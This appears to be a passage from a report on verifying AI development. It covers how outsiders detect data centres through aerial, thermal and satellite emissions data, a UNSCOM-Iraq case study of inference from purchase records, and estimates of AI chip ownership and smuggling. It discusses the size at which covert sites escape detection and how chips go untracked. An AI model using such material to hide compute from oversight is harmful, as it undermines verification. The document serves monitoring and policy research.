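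The Southern Environmental Law Center had SouthWings, another non-profit, photograph xAI's data centre from an aeroplane. The pictures, taken at the end of March, showed 35 turbines, far more than anyone had previously known about, according to the Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). On 9 April a coalition of local and conservation groups sent this finding to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits, and accused xAI of breaking the federal Clean Air Act.

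An ordinary photograph cannot show whether a turbine is running, and 20 of the machines might have been spares, so the campaigners had thermal images taken in April. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said nearly all the turbines were giving off a lot of heat.

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* recounts that county officials maintained xAI's turbines did not need a permit, despite a long-standing federal policy that they did. In June the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. On 2 July the county approved a permit for 15 turbines. Wittenberg (2025), *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported that until then none of the turbines had a permit or any controls on smog-forming pollution. xAI told the TV station WREG that its new controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The Law Center replied in *Memphis health leaders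 grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the county had ignored turbines the permit did not cover.

The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the permit. On 15 December the county's air pollution board heard the appeal for seven hours and upheld the permit six to one. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, noted that more than 30 temporary turbines had also run at the site under a 364-day rule.

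In April 2025, xAI had applied for permission for 15 turbines but had permission for none, though the Federation of American Scientists study later described 35 turbines at a site that had permission for 15, and called this a clear violation. The turbines beyond those 15 were "undeclared" in the sense that xAI's application left them out, but the county and the campaigners disagreed about whether any rule obliged the company to report them. An aerial photograph established the number of turbines within days, but after eight months of hearings and appeals there was still no agreement on whether they had been lawful.

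Outsiders also had advantages in Memphis that a search for a covert training run would lack. xAI had publicised Colossus, so its location was known. The application gave a figure to compare the count with. A campaign group could legally hire a plane in the US, and the site's neighbours had a reason to complain.

### Exhaust over Southaven

A satellite image showed only 12 turbines at Colossus by 19 October 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists study concluded that xAI was now obeying the rules. That was a fair conclusion about that site. But according to a lawsuit the NAACP filed later, xAI was installing 27 more turbines without permits over the same months, a short way across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. They were meant to power the company's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, about a mile from the plant. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones,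 2026) dates their installation to between August and December 2025. The turbine count at Colossus was therefore correct but gave little information about what the company was doing overall.

Outsiders tracked the Southaven plant using several kinds of evidence. Floodlight published thermal drone footage. A month after the suit, the NAACP's lawyers counted 33 turbines in a request for emergency action, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. By August 2026, the company's reports to a Mississippi regulator listed 69.

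Gauld and colleagues also used a method that does not require counting machines. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide over the continental United States every hour in daylight. The researchers compared readings from April to July 2025, before the plant started, with those from the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres of the plant had risen by half, and the highest readings had moved from the city of Memphis to a spot just north of the plant, consistent with the wind direction.

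They then looked for other explanations. Another power station stands nearby, but its monitors showed low emissions in both periods. Weaker wind lets pollution build up, but the wind had weakened by only about 15%. To measure the plant's output, they rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of images at a time to make a faint plume stand out from the background. They tested the procedure on seven power stations with monitors in their chimneys. Its estimates were too low by a factor of about 1.8, so they corrected for that.

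The plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. Mississippi's March permit for 41 permanent turbines with modern pollution controls implied about 47 kilograms an hour. The plant was emitting roughly 19 times as much, mainly because xAI was still relying on 69 temporary turbines, only 14 of which had the controls. The researchers add that emissions at the permitted level would have been too faint for their method to detect.

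A plume grows and shrinks with use, so it shows how heavily turbines are running, which a photograph can't. The estimated emissions were lower than the number of turbines on site would suggest, and Gauld and colleagues inferred that xAI was running only part of the fleet. However, the researchers already knew where to look and when the turbines had arrived.

A federal judge refused in October 2026 to let the US Justice Department have the NAACP's suit against xAI thrown out, and xAI has since lost its own bid to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

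Heat images have also shown that a building was not running after its reported start date. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt data-centre building in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. All its rooftop coolers were installed, but a drone's thermal camera found them uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. These surveys used drones, which need to get close, but satellites with thermal cameras may eventually do the same job. One launched in March 2026 can pick out features about 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists study recommends trying such images on data centres.

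### How small a site can be

All these examples are very large. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how the visible signs change as a site shrinks, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it. They measured size in H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks or behaves like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size; in power records, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and big campuses |
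| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Very many mid-size businesses |

The first row relies on a mismatch between the size of a building and its cooling. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the smaller ones do. A small building with a row of tall cooling towers beside it is therefore unusual. A site with a tenth as many chips has no such towers, and its cooling looks like that of any large hotel.

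Power records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency could work through the shorter list. But chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, constant loads, so a flat 10-megawatt load is easy to notice but hard to attribute to a data centre. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

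The main test of how well images work at these sizes used Joshua Clymer's computer program, the *Data Center Classifier* (2025). The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this and the cooling argument that sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

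They caution that the figure rests on a single open study. Such a study can show that detection is possible at a certain size, but not at what size it stops being possible. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish. Four misses are very few for estimating a size limit. They also say that deliberate concealment, which they have not studied closely, would make even much larger sites harder to find.

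A high success rate on a sample also doesn't mean that a program can reliably pick out data centres across a whole country, because they are rare among large buildings. Suppose that a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 100 are data centres. A program that recognises all 100 but also wrongly flags one in every hundred of the other buildings would return about 1,100 candidates, fewer than one in ten of them data centres. Investigators would then have to check the candidates by other means. This may be why the figure of 10 megawatts looks optimistic compared with the experience of Epoch AI, whose analysts study real sites and still worry about missing those under 100 megawatts.

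### The case against relying on pictures

In late 2024 Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how computing power spreads. As the Federation of American Scientists study summarises their reasons, an image reveals little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. According to the study, images can't show chips under a roof, but they can still independently confirm what a company has built and how far construction has got, and give a broad idea of capacity.

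Epoch AI's work has since weakened one of the objections. Its analysts can usually estimate a site's power to within a factor of 1.4, though they need permits and company statements to make full use of that estimate. Images taken during construction can help answer another objection, because the foundations sometimes show how the builders plan to arrange the racks. Once the roof is on, investigators can see this only if someone kept earlier images.

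The two sides disagree less than they seem to about finding a site nobody has mentioned, which is the question that matters most here. The Federation of American Scientists study describes visible-light images as poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Clouds get in the way, and a recent sharp image can cost thousands of dollars. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database and drew on its data, so the study's agreement with Epoch AI about Colossus should not count as independent confirmation.

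Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor buildings but expect more from tracking chips from the factory. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. They add that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate and that few companies make them.

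Baker and colleagues see images as most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious-looking sites. Without a visit, the suspicion usually remains unresolved. Baker and colleagues would also look at what suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment say publicly or disclose privately.

### What remains out of sight

Even a correct estimate of a data centre's power does not show how much computing it can do, because some chips do more computing per watt than others. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 megawatts, and Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has less power, at 946 megawatts, but an estimated capacity of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Where the chips are unknown, Epoch AI's analysts infer them from what the owner had recently bought, allowing three months for installation.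 This inference would be wrong if a company put its newest chips somewhere unexpected, and photographs would not reveal the error.

The method also works in countries that publish less. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But that estimate also depends on knowing that the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips.

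The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret. A government that found a breach at such a site could struggle to decide whom to accuse.

Watching a data centre for longer does little to distinguish training from inference. The outside changes very little after construction, and cars in the car park show only that staff are inside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that a power meter at the site could often detect training from the way the load rises and falls about once a second, although other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger a detection.

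## Counting purchases in Iraq: a correct inference and then a false one

When outsiders cannot see the chips in a data centre, they infer them from its owner's recent purchases. United Nations inspectors in Iraq relied on purchase records in much the same way in the 1990s. They had toured laboratories and questioned scientists for more than three years and found very little when, in 1995, records of Iraq's purchases abroad revealed its biological weapons programme. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States wrongly inferred from the remaining gaps in the accounts that Iraq had hidden stocks.

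### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and destroy them under international supervision. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. That August it admitted to some military research on three bacteria, and it later claimed that the work had involved ten people and produced ten papers.

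*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a 1996 account of the inspections, describes the evidence from the early years as "only shreds". The breakthrough came in late 1994, when inspectors learned how much growth medium Iraq had imported. Laboratories culture bacteria on this nutrient mixture, and hospitals use it to identify infections. UNSCOM explained its reasoning in an April 1995 report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

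By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of medium a year. In 1988 alone, a state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes. The hospitals would have needed almost two centuries to use it up, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five years. Iraq replied that the agency had been buying for the Ministry of Health and had made a one-off mistake. UNSCOM checked this explanation against the details of the orders:

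- Hospitals normally get medium in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened. This medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
- The agency had not bought the types that hospitals use most.
- The ministry went on buying small amounts through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.
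- Iraq had bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, so 1988 was not a one-off.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraqi officials claimed that they had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war, along with all the paperwork. None of it had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and Iraq had never sent the affected hospitals replacements, though it had plenty left. The officials produced delivery documents, then admitted that they had "recreated" them.

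Other evidence supported the same inference. Iraq denied trying to order particular strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed that it had. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for equipment bound for a plant called Al Hakam, which it said made animal feed. The plans would have made Al Hakam one of the largest feed plants in the world, yet Iraq could not show that it had ever announced the project publicly, and no foreign contractor had visited. The plant's animal building had expensive air filters that suited work with infectious material but served no purpose in a feed plant.

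UNSCOM reported a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these materials for biological weapons and had used some of them, but it did not claim to know how much Iraq had made. The evidence was strong partly because much of it came from outside Iraq, since UNSCOM had asked the governments of former suppliers for information. Iraqi officials who could forge hospital receipts had no way to alter a foreign seller's files, just as the KGB could not alter the wind records in Colorado. At least two members of the Security Council had begun pressing for an end to trade sanctions on Iraq. According to the 1996 account, the growth-medium evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

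### The admissions of July and August 1995

UNSCOM described what happened next in a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), published that October. At the end of May, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to address the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. On 1 July Iraqi officials told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme and made large quantities of two agents, the organisms or toxins that such weapons carry. They denied ever putting either agent into a weapon, and repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August.

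UNSCOM's experts had read a draft of that declaration in July and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and medium use to explain the missing medium. The omissions also seemed designed to hide any link between the programme and the military.

On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. The Iraqi government invited UNSCOM's chairman back, blamed Hussein Kamel for the concealment and withdrew its declaration. On 17 August officials admitted that Iraq had worked on more agents at more sites than it had declared, and had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq later revised the number of bombs to 157. On 20 August, as the chairman's team was leaving for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping at a farm that he said belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked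 chicken house there, the team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, mostly about nuclear work.

Iraq admitted making biological agents five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, so the purchase records deserve much of the credit for that admission. But the records showed only that Iraq had probably made the agents. Iraq did not admit that it had filled weapons with them until after he defected.

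The August disclosures also embarrassed UNSCOM. In June it had reported a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes. According to a UN summary, *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, it had seen no pattern in the remaining uncertainties that suggested a concealed programme. The new documents showed that Iraq's programme to make VX, a nerve agent, was much larger than Iraq had admitted. UNSCOM later acknowledged that its favourable conclusions had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. After August 1995 it wanted documents or physical evidence for everything, including Iraq's claims to have destroyed weapons.

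### Accounts that would not balance

The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) contains UNSCOM's report on its attempt at a full material accounting. The method worked well for missiles. The supplier of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles provided delivery data and engine serial numbers. Inspectors also dug up remains of engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq had destroyed without supervision. By November 1997, UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819.

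Growth medium has no serial numbers, and bacteria consume it. In principle the accounts should still balance:

medium acquired = medium used + medium lost + medium destroyed + medium still in stock

International experts reviewed Iraq's figures in July 1998 and could not verify any part of this balance. UNSCOM could confirm the largest foreign orders, but Iraq had left out at least 600 kilograms of other imports and had no documents for its local purchases. Iraq had calculated how much medium it used from the amount of agent it claimed to have made, and that amount was largely an estimate.

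The losses were even less certain. Iraq claimed that it lost more than 900 kilograms of medium when thieves broke into a school where it had stored equipment during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that no medium had ever been there, and it suspected that Iraq had chosen the figure to make its accounts balance. Iraq had also burnt and buried some medium beside Al Hakam in 1991. Inspectors confirmed this in 1995 but could not tell how much.

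UNSCOM was not even sure what it had itself destroyed. In 1996 it supervised the destruction of 22 tonnes of medium, but Iraq had already opened many of the containers, and some had the wrong labels. For one type, UNSCOM's estimate of the amount destroyed ranged from 200 to 470 kilograms, depending on how it interpreted the labels.

Iraq admitted that its weapons programme had used up the 17 tonnes of growth medium missing in 1995, and that a state drug company had supplied a cover story. Officials wrote false papers showing that the medium had gone to regions that had seen riots, because nobody could trace it there. The first gap had therefore been a fair sign of guilt.

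UNSCOM then calculated a new gap by adding the amounts that Iraq claimed to have used or lost to the amounts that UNSCOM had destroyed, and comparing the total with known imports. It rejected Iraq's story of the theft. At least 460, 80, 520 and 1,100 kilograms of the four main types of medium were unaccounted for. The total was at least 2,160 kilograms, about a twentieth of the more than 40 tonnes that Iraq acknowledged importing in 1988.

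UNSCOM called these figures minimums because it might not have known about all of Iraq's imports. But the figures also depended on Iraq's own estimates of how much medium it had used. If Iraq had used more than it admitted, the true gap was smaller. UNSCOM said it had no information about what had happened to the missing medium. Iraq might have kept it or used it to make agent that it never declared.

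In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure and Iraq controlled most of the information. UNSCOM also had good reason to doubt Iraqi accounts of destruction. In 1992, to hide its work on building its own missile engines, Iraq had declared 89 missiles destroyed when the true number was 83. Requiring Iraq to account for its weapons was a sensible way to decide whether it had met its obligations, but a country can fail to account for old weapons without having any left.

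### From missing records to hidden weapons

Inspections stopped at the end of 1998. When they resumed four years later under a new body, UNMOVIC, most of the questions it had inherited were still open, according to the Arms Control Association. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq's latest declaration left out about 650 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had acknowledged importing in 1999. He thought the omission was probably deliberate because a table was missing and the pages had been renumbered, according to the text printed by The Independent. Blix saw "strong indications" that Iraq had kept some anthrax after the date it claimed to have destroyed it, and added that it "might still exist", as quoted in the British Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

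A White House paper from the weeks before the invasion was less careful. UNSCOM had reported that it could not trace 2,160 kilograms of raw material. The paper presented this figure as part of the evidence for undeclared agents, under a heading about anthrax and other undeclared biological agents. It argued that the material was enough to make three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared.

American intelligence agencies made the same leap more explicitly about chemical weapons. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry into the failure, attributed this estimate largely to discrepancies in Iraq's accounts and assumptions about what Iraq could make from the missing ingredients.

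One of those discrepancies came from a document that UNSCOM found in 1998. It indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might still have had them. Iraqi officials took the document back from the chief inspector, and American analysts saw this as a sign that it was incriminating. The analysts admitted in October 2002 that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

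If Iraq had destroyed everything in secret, it now had to prove that it had destroyed things it had never fully recorded. In early March 2003, Iraq was preparing to propose a way to verify the amounts of VX and anthrax it claimed to have destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). The invasion began later that month.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led task force, searched the country and interviewed people from the former programmes. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported that Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war.

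The group's account of the biological programme, which the WMD Commission summarises, explains why the records were so poor. Saddam at first meant to keep part of the programme, but inspections were more intrusive than he had expected, so in 1991 he ordered Hussein Kamel to destroy the stocks in secret. Iraq kept the Al Hakam plant and its staff, and lied about them until 1995. UNSCOM oversaw the plant's destruction in 1996, and the group judged that this effectively ended Iraq's large-scale biological ambitions.

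The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq "appears" to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons and "probably" destroyed the remaining bulk agent. It also found reasons for suspicion, including that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and that Iraq's intelligence service had continued some small-scale biological work. Iraqi scientists had studied how to make growth medium in Iraq, though the group found no direct evidence that anyone had used it to make anthrax after 1991. None of this amounted to the stocks or the active programme that the American agencies had described.

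The gaps in Iraq's accounts had several causes other than hidden weapons. The most important was that Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present or adequate records. Its bookkeeping was also poor, and many figures in its declarations came from memory or from working backwards. Its evidence for how many biological bombs it had destroyed, for example, came from a few pages of an army officer's diary. In July 1998 UNSCOM's inspectors watched Iraqi officials try to agree on how much of one toxin the country had made.

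Iraq was also unwilling to admit the destruction, because doing so would have revealed what it had possessed. An Iraqi general, Amer al-Saadi, acknowledged in 1998 that hiding the programme had been a political decision, and that hiding its destruction had followed from that. According to the survey group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy stocks, so many of the officials who dealt with the inspectors may not have known the truth.

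At least one cause of the gap was past weapons work. A former participant told the Iraq Survey Group that between 1989 and early 1991 Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of the supposedly lost medium to make anthrax that it never declared. If so, that would explain about half of the 1,100-kilogram gap for that type of medium. Iraq had lied about it, and UNSCOM had been right to reject the story about the school, but the missing medium no longer existed.

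### Why the same kind of evidence failed

A gap in the accounts shows that the records and the known facts differ, but not why. The missing item may be in a secret store, or someone may have used it, sold it, thrown it away or miscounted it. The original figure may also have been wrong. This applies to chip records as well as to records of growth medium.

The likelihood ratio, used to compare explanations for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, also shows how the inferences of 1995 and 2003 differed. In 1995 the alternative to a weapons programme was a mistake in buying supplies for hospitals. If, for illustration, half of all secret weapons programmes would leave purchase records like Iraq's, and a hospital supply system would make such a mistake once in a thousand times, the records would favour a weapons programme by 500 to one.

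In 2003 the rival explanation for the gaps in Iraq's records was that it had destroyed its stocks without documenting this properly. Gaps were almost certain either way. If the chance of finding them was 95% with hidden stocks and 90% without, the likelihood ratio was barely above one, and the gaps should hardly have changed anyone's opinion.

The two inferences also concerned different times. Orders placed in 1988 were good evidence of what Iraq was doing in the following years, but much weaker evidence of what it possessed in 2003, after a war, seven years of inspections and the demolition of its main plant.

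### What the Robb–Silberman commission concluded

The WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported to President Bush in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons (quoted in the Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission*).

The agencies had earlier made the opposite error and underestimated Iraq. Before the Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but after Hussein Kamel's defection Iraq declared more than 30,000. Iraq's nuclear work had also surprised them. Analysts then expected Iraq to be hiding more than they could see, and after inspections ended in 1998 they had little reliable information to correct that expectation.

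US intelligence agencies became steadily more confident in their assessments of Iraq's biological programme. In 1997 they expected Iraq to wait until sanctions ended or inspectors left before making new agent. By 1999 they thought it was probably continuing to develop and produce biological agents. In October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and judged that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Gaps in Iraq's accounts contributed to this change, but the agencies relied mainly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story of mobile weapons laboratories turned out to be invented.

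The commission thought it reasonable, given Iraq's record, to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons. But it objected that this hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts required proof that Iraq did not have weapons and explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi denial and deception. One CIA memorandum argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UNSCOM indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. The commission pointed out that the analysts seem never to have considered that the searches had failed because there was nothing to find.

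Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most American agencies believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts called a cover story. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation. In 1995 UNSCOM had checked Iraq's explanation for its growth media purchases against the packaging, the types and the other orders, and the explanation had failed each time. Iraq's explanation for the tubes fitted the details, but most of the agencies set those details aside.

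The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It blamed the failure on biological weapons mainly on strong assumptions about Iraq's intentions, which had led analysts to accept one man's reports as sufficient evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar conclusion in July 2004. It said "groupthink" had kept CIA analysts from considering that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

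The commission also faulted the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It accepted that doubts would have remained even if the agencies had recruited one of Saddam's confidants. Earlier estimates had stated only that Iraq could have biological weapons, and the gaps in Iraq's accounts never supported a stronger conclusion.

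## Counting AI chips: production, ownership, smuggling and money

UNSCOM could account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles, whose engines had serial numbers, but never for its bacterial growth medium. AI chips are more like the missiles, because they have serial numbers, can't be grown like bacteria, and typically last three to six years. They also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten identify advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as a bottleneck alongside chip making, memory and lithography. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and no other company can match its scale.

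An inspectorate could therefore follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre, and halt production at any plant it could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips, because a secret factory able to make frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. But tracking new chips would not locate the millions that companies have already sold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that neither the US government nor Nvidia had a clear picture of where smuggled chips were going.

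### From company accounts to owners

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, which starts with money. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each model of chip, mostly from what Nvidia tells investors, and combines this with estimated prices:

chips shipped = revenue from a model ÷ price per chip

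Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* added the other large makers and put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

The chips are then divided among owners. Nvidia has told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the companies' total capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's budget even as Meta spent more on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

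The evidence is better for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips and publishes a lot about them. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later, so each added chip came with about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity. During 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, and Epoch AI used ratios like this to infer how many chips the company had added.

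Ownership data does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI lists sites in a separate database of data centres, which covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership data also does not show who uses the chips, because many developers rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) began to estimate how much computing capacity five leading developers use.

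Timing also introduces errors. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips, often to a company that builds servers, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures leave out. So at any time, many chips don't appear in any data centre's records for ordinary reasons.

### The 4.5 million without a named owner

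Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

The traced chips appear to belong to only seven companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. CoreWeave's 850,000 and xAI's 550,000 bring the total for the seven to 15.7 million.

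Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to everyone else. That last group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-sponsored national projects, and firms such as Tesla, which has reported owning 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for.

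They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. It is not an estimate of how many chips anyone is hiding, because a chip may be missing from the count just because its owner is too small for analysts to have looked into. Estimating the hidden number would take evidence that someone had gathered the missing chips in one place. Iraq's unaccounted-for growth medium was ambiguous in the same way.

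Even as an upper bound, the figure covers only chips with unknown owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record how owners use their chips, so one of the seven companies could in principle run a covert project entirely on chips that count as traced.

The count also goes out of date quickly. In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* (2026), reported that the number of AI chips was expected to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, a perfect count from December 2025 would cover less than half the chips that exist a year later.

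### Estimates of smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chips that reach China despite these rules are the best-studied example of AI hardware going untracked.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, resellers buy small batches through shell companies in other Asian countries. In the other, a cloud company acts as a front, orders directly from chip or server makers, and sends some of the chips on. For the first route, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising openly and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings, some probably fake. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

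Multiplying such wide ranges gives a very wide estimate. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their median had risen elevenfold since 2023, when they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. One adapts Grunewald and Fist's count of sellers. The other starts from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts them:

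smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that was real and reached China ÷ share that came to light

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, influenced by research on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are caught, with a range from 10% to either 60% or 80% (the report gives both). An estimate that assumes 10% is eight times as large as one that assumes 80%. The method based on alleged cases gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on sellers gave 700,000. Epoch AI's combined median was 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

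Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, has published a third estimate. Epoch AI compared all three:

| Estimate | Years | Chips: median (90% interval) | H100-equivalents: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

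The estimates are close to one another, but their agreement adds little evidence because they are not independent. Zakaria projected forward from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of Grunewald and Fist's model. The same problem arose when several émigrés repeated one rumour about Sverdlovsk. Epoch AI's range is also probably too narrow, because it averaged two estimates as if their errors were unrelated, although some of the same cases appear in both of its lists.

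Smuggling a chip violates American export rules, but the chip may not be used for covert training. Selling such chips is legal inside China, and many buyers may use them for ordinary business. Investigators also cannot tell from a national total which developer used which chips, a question central to the dispute over how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

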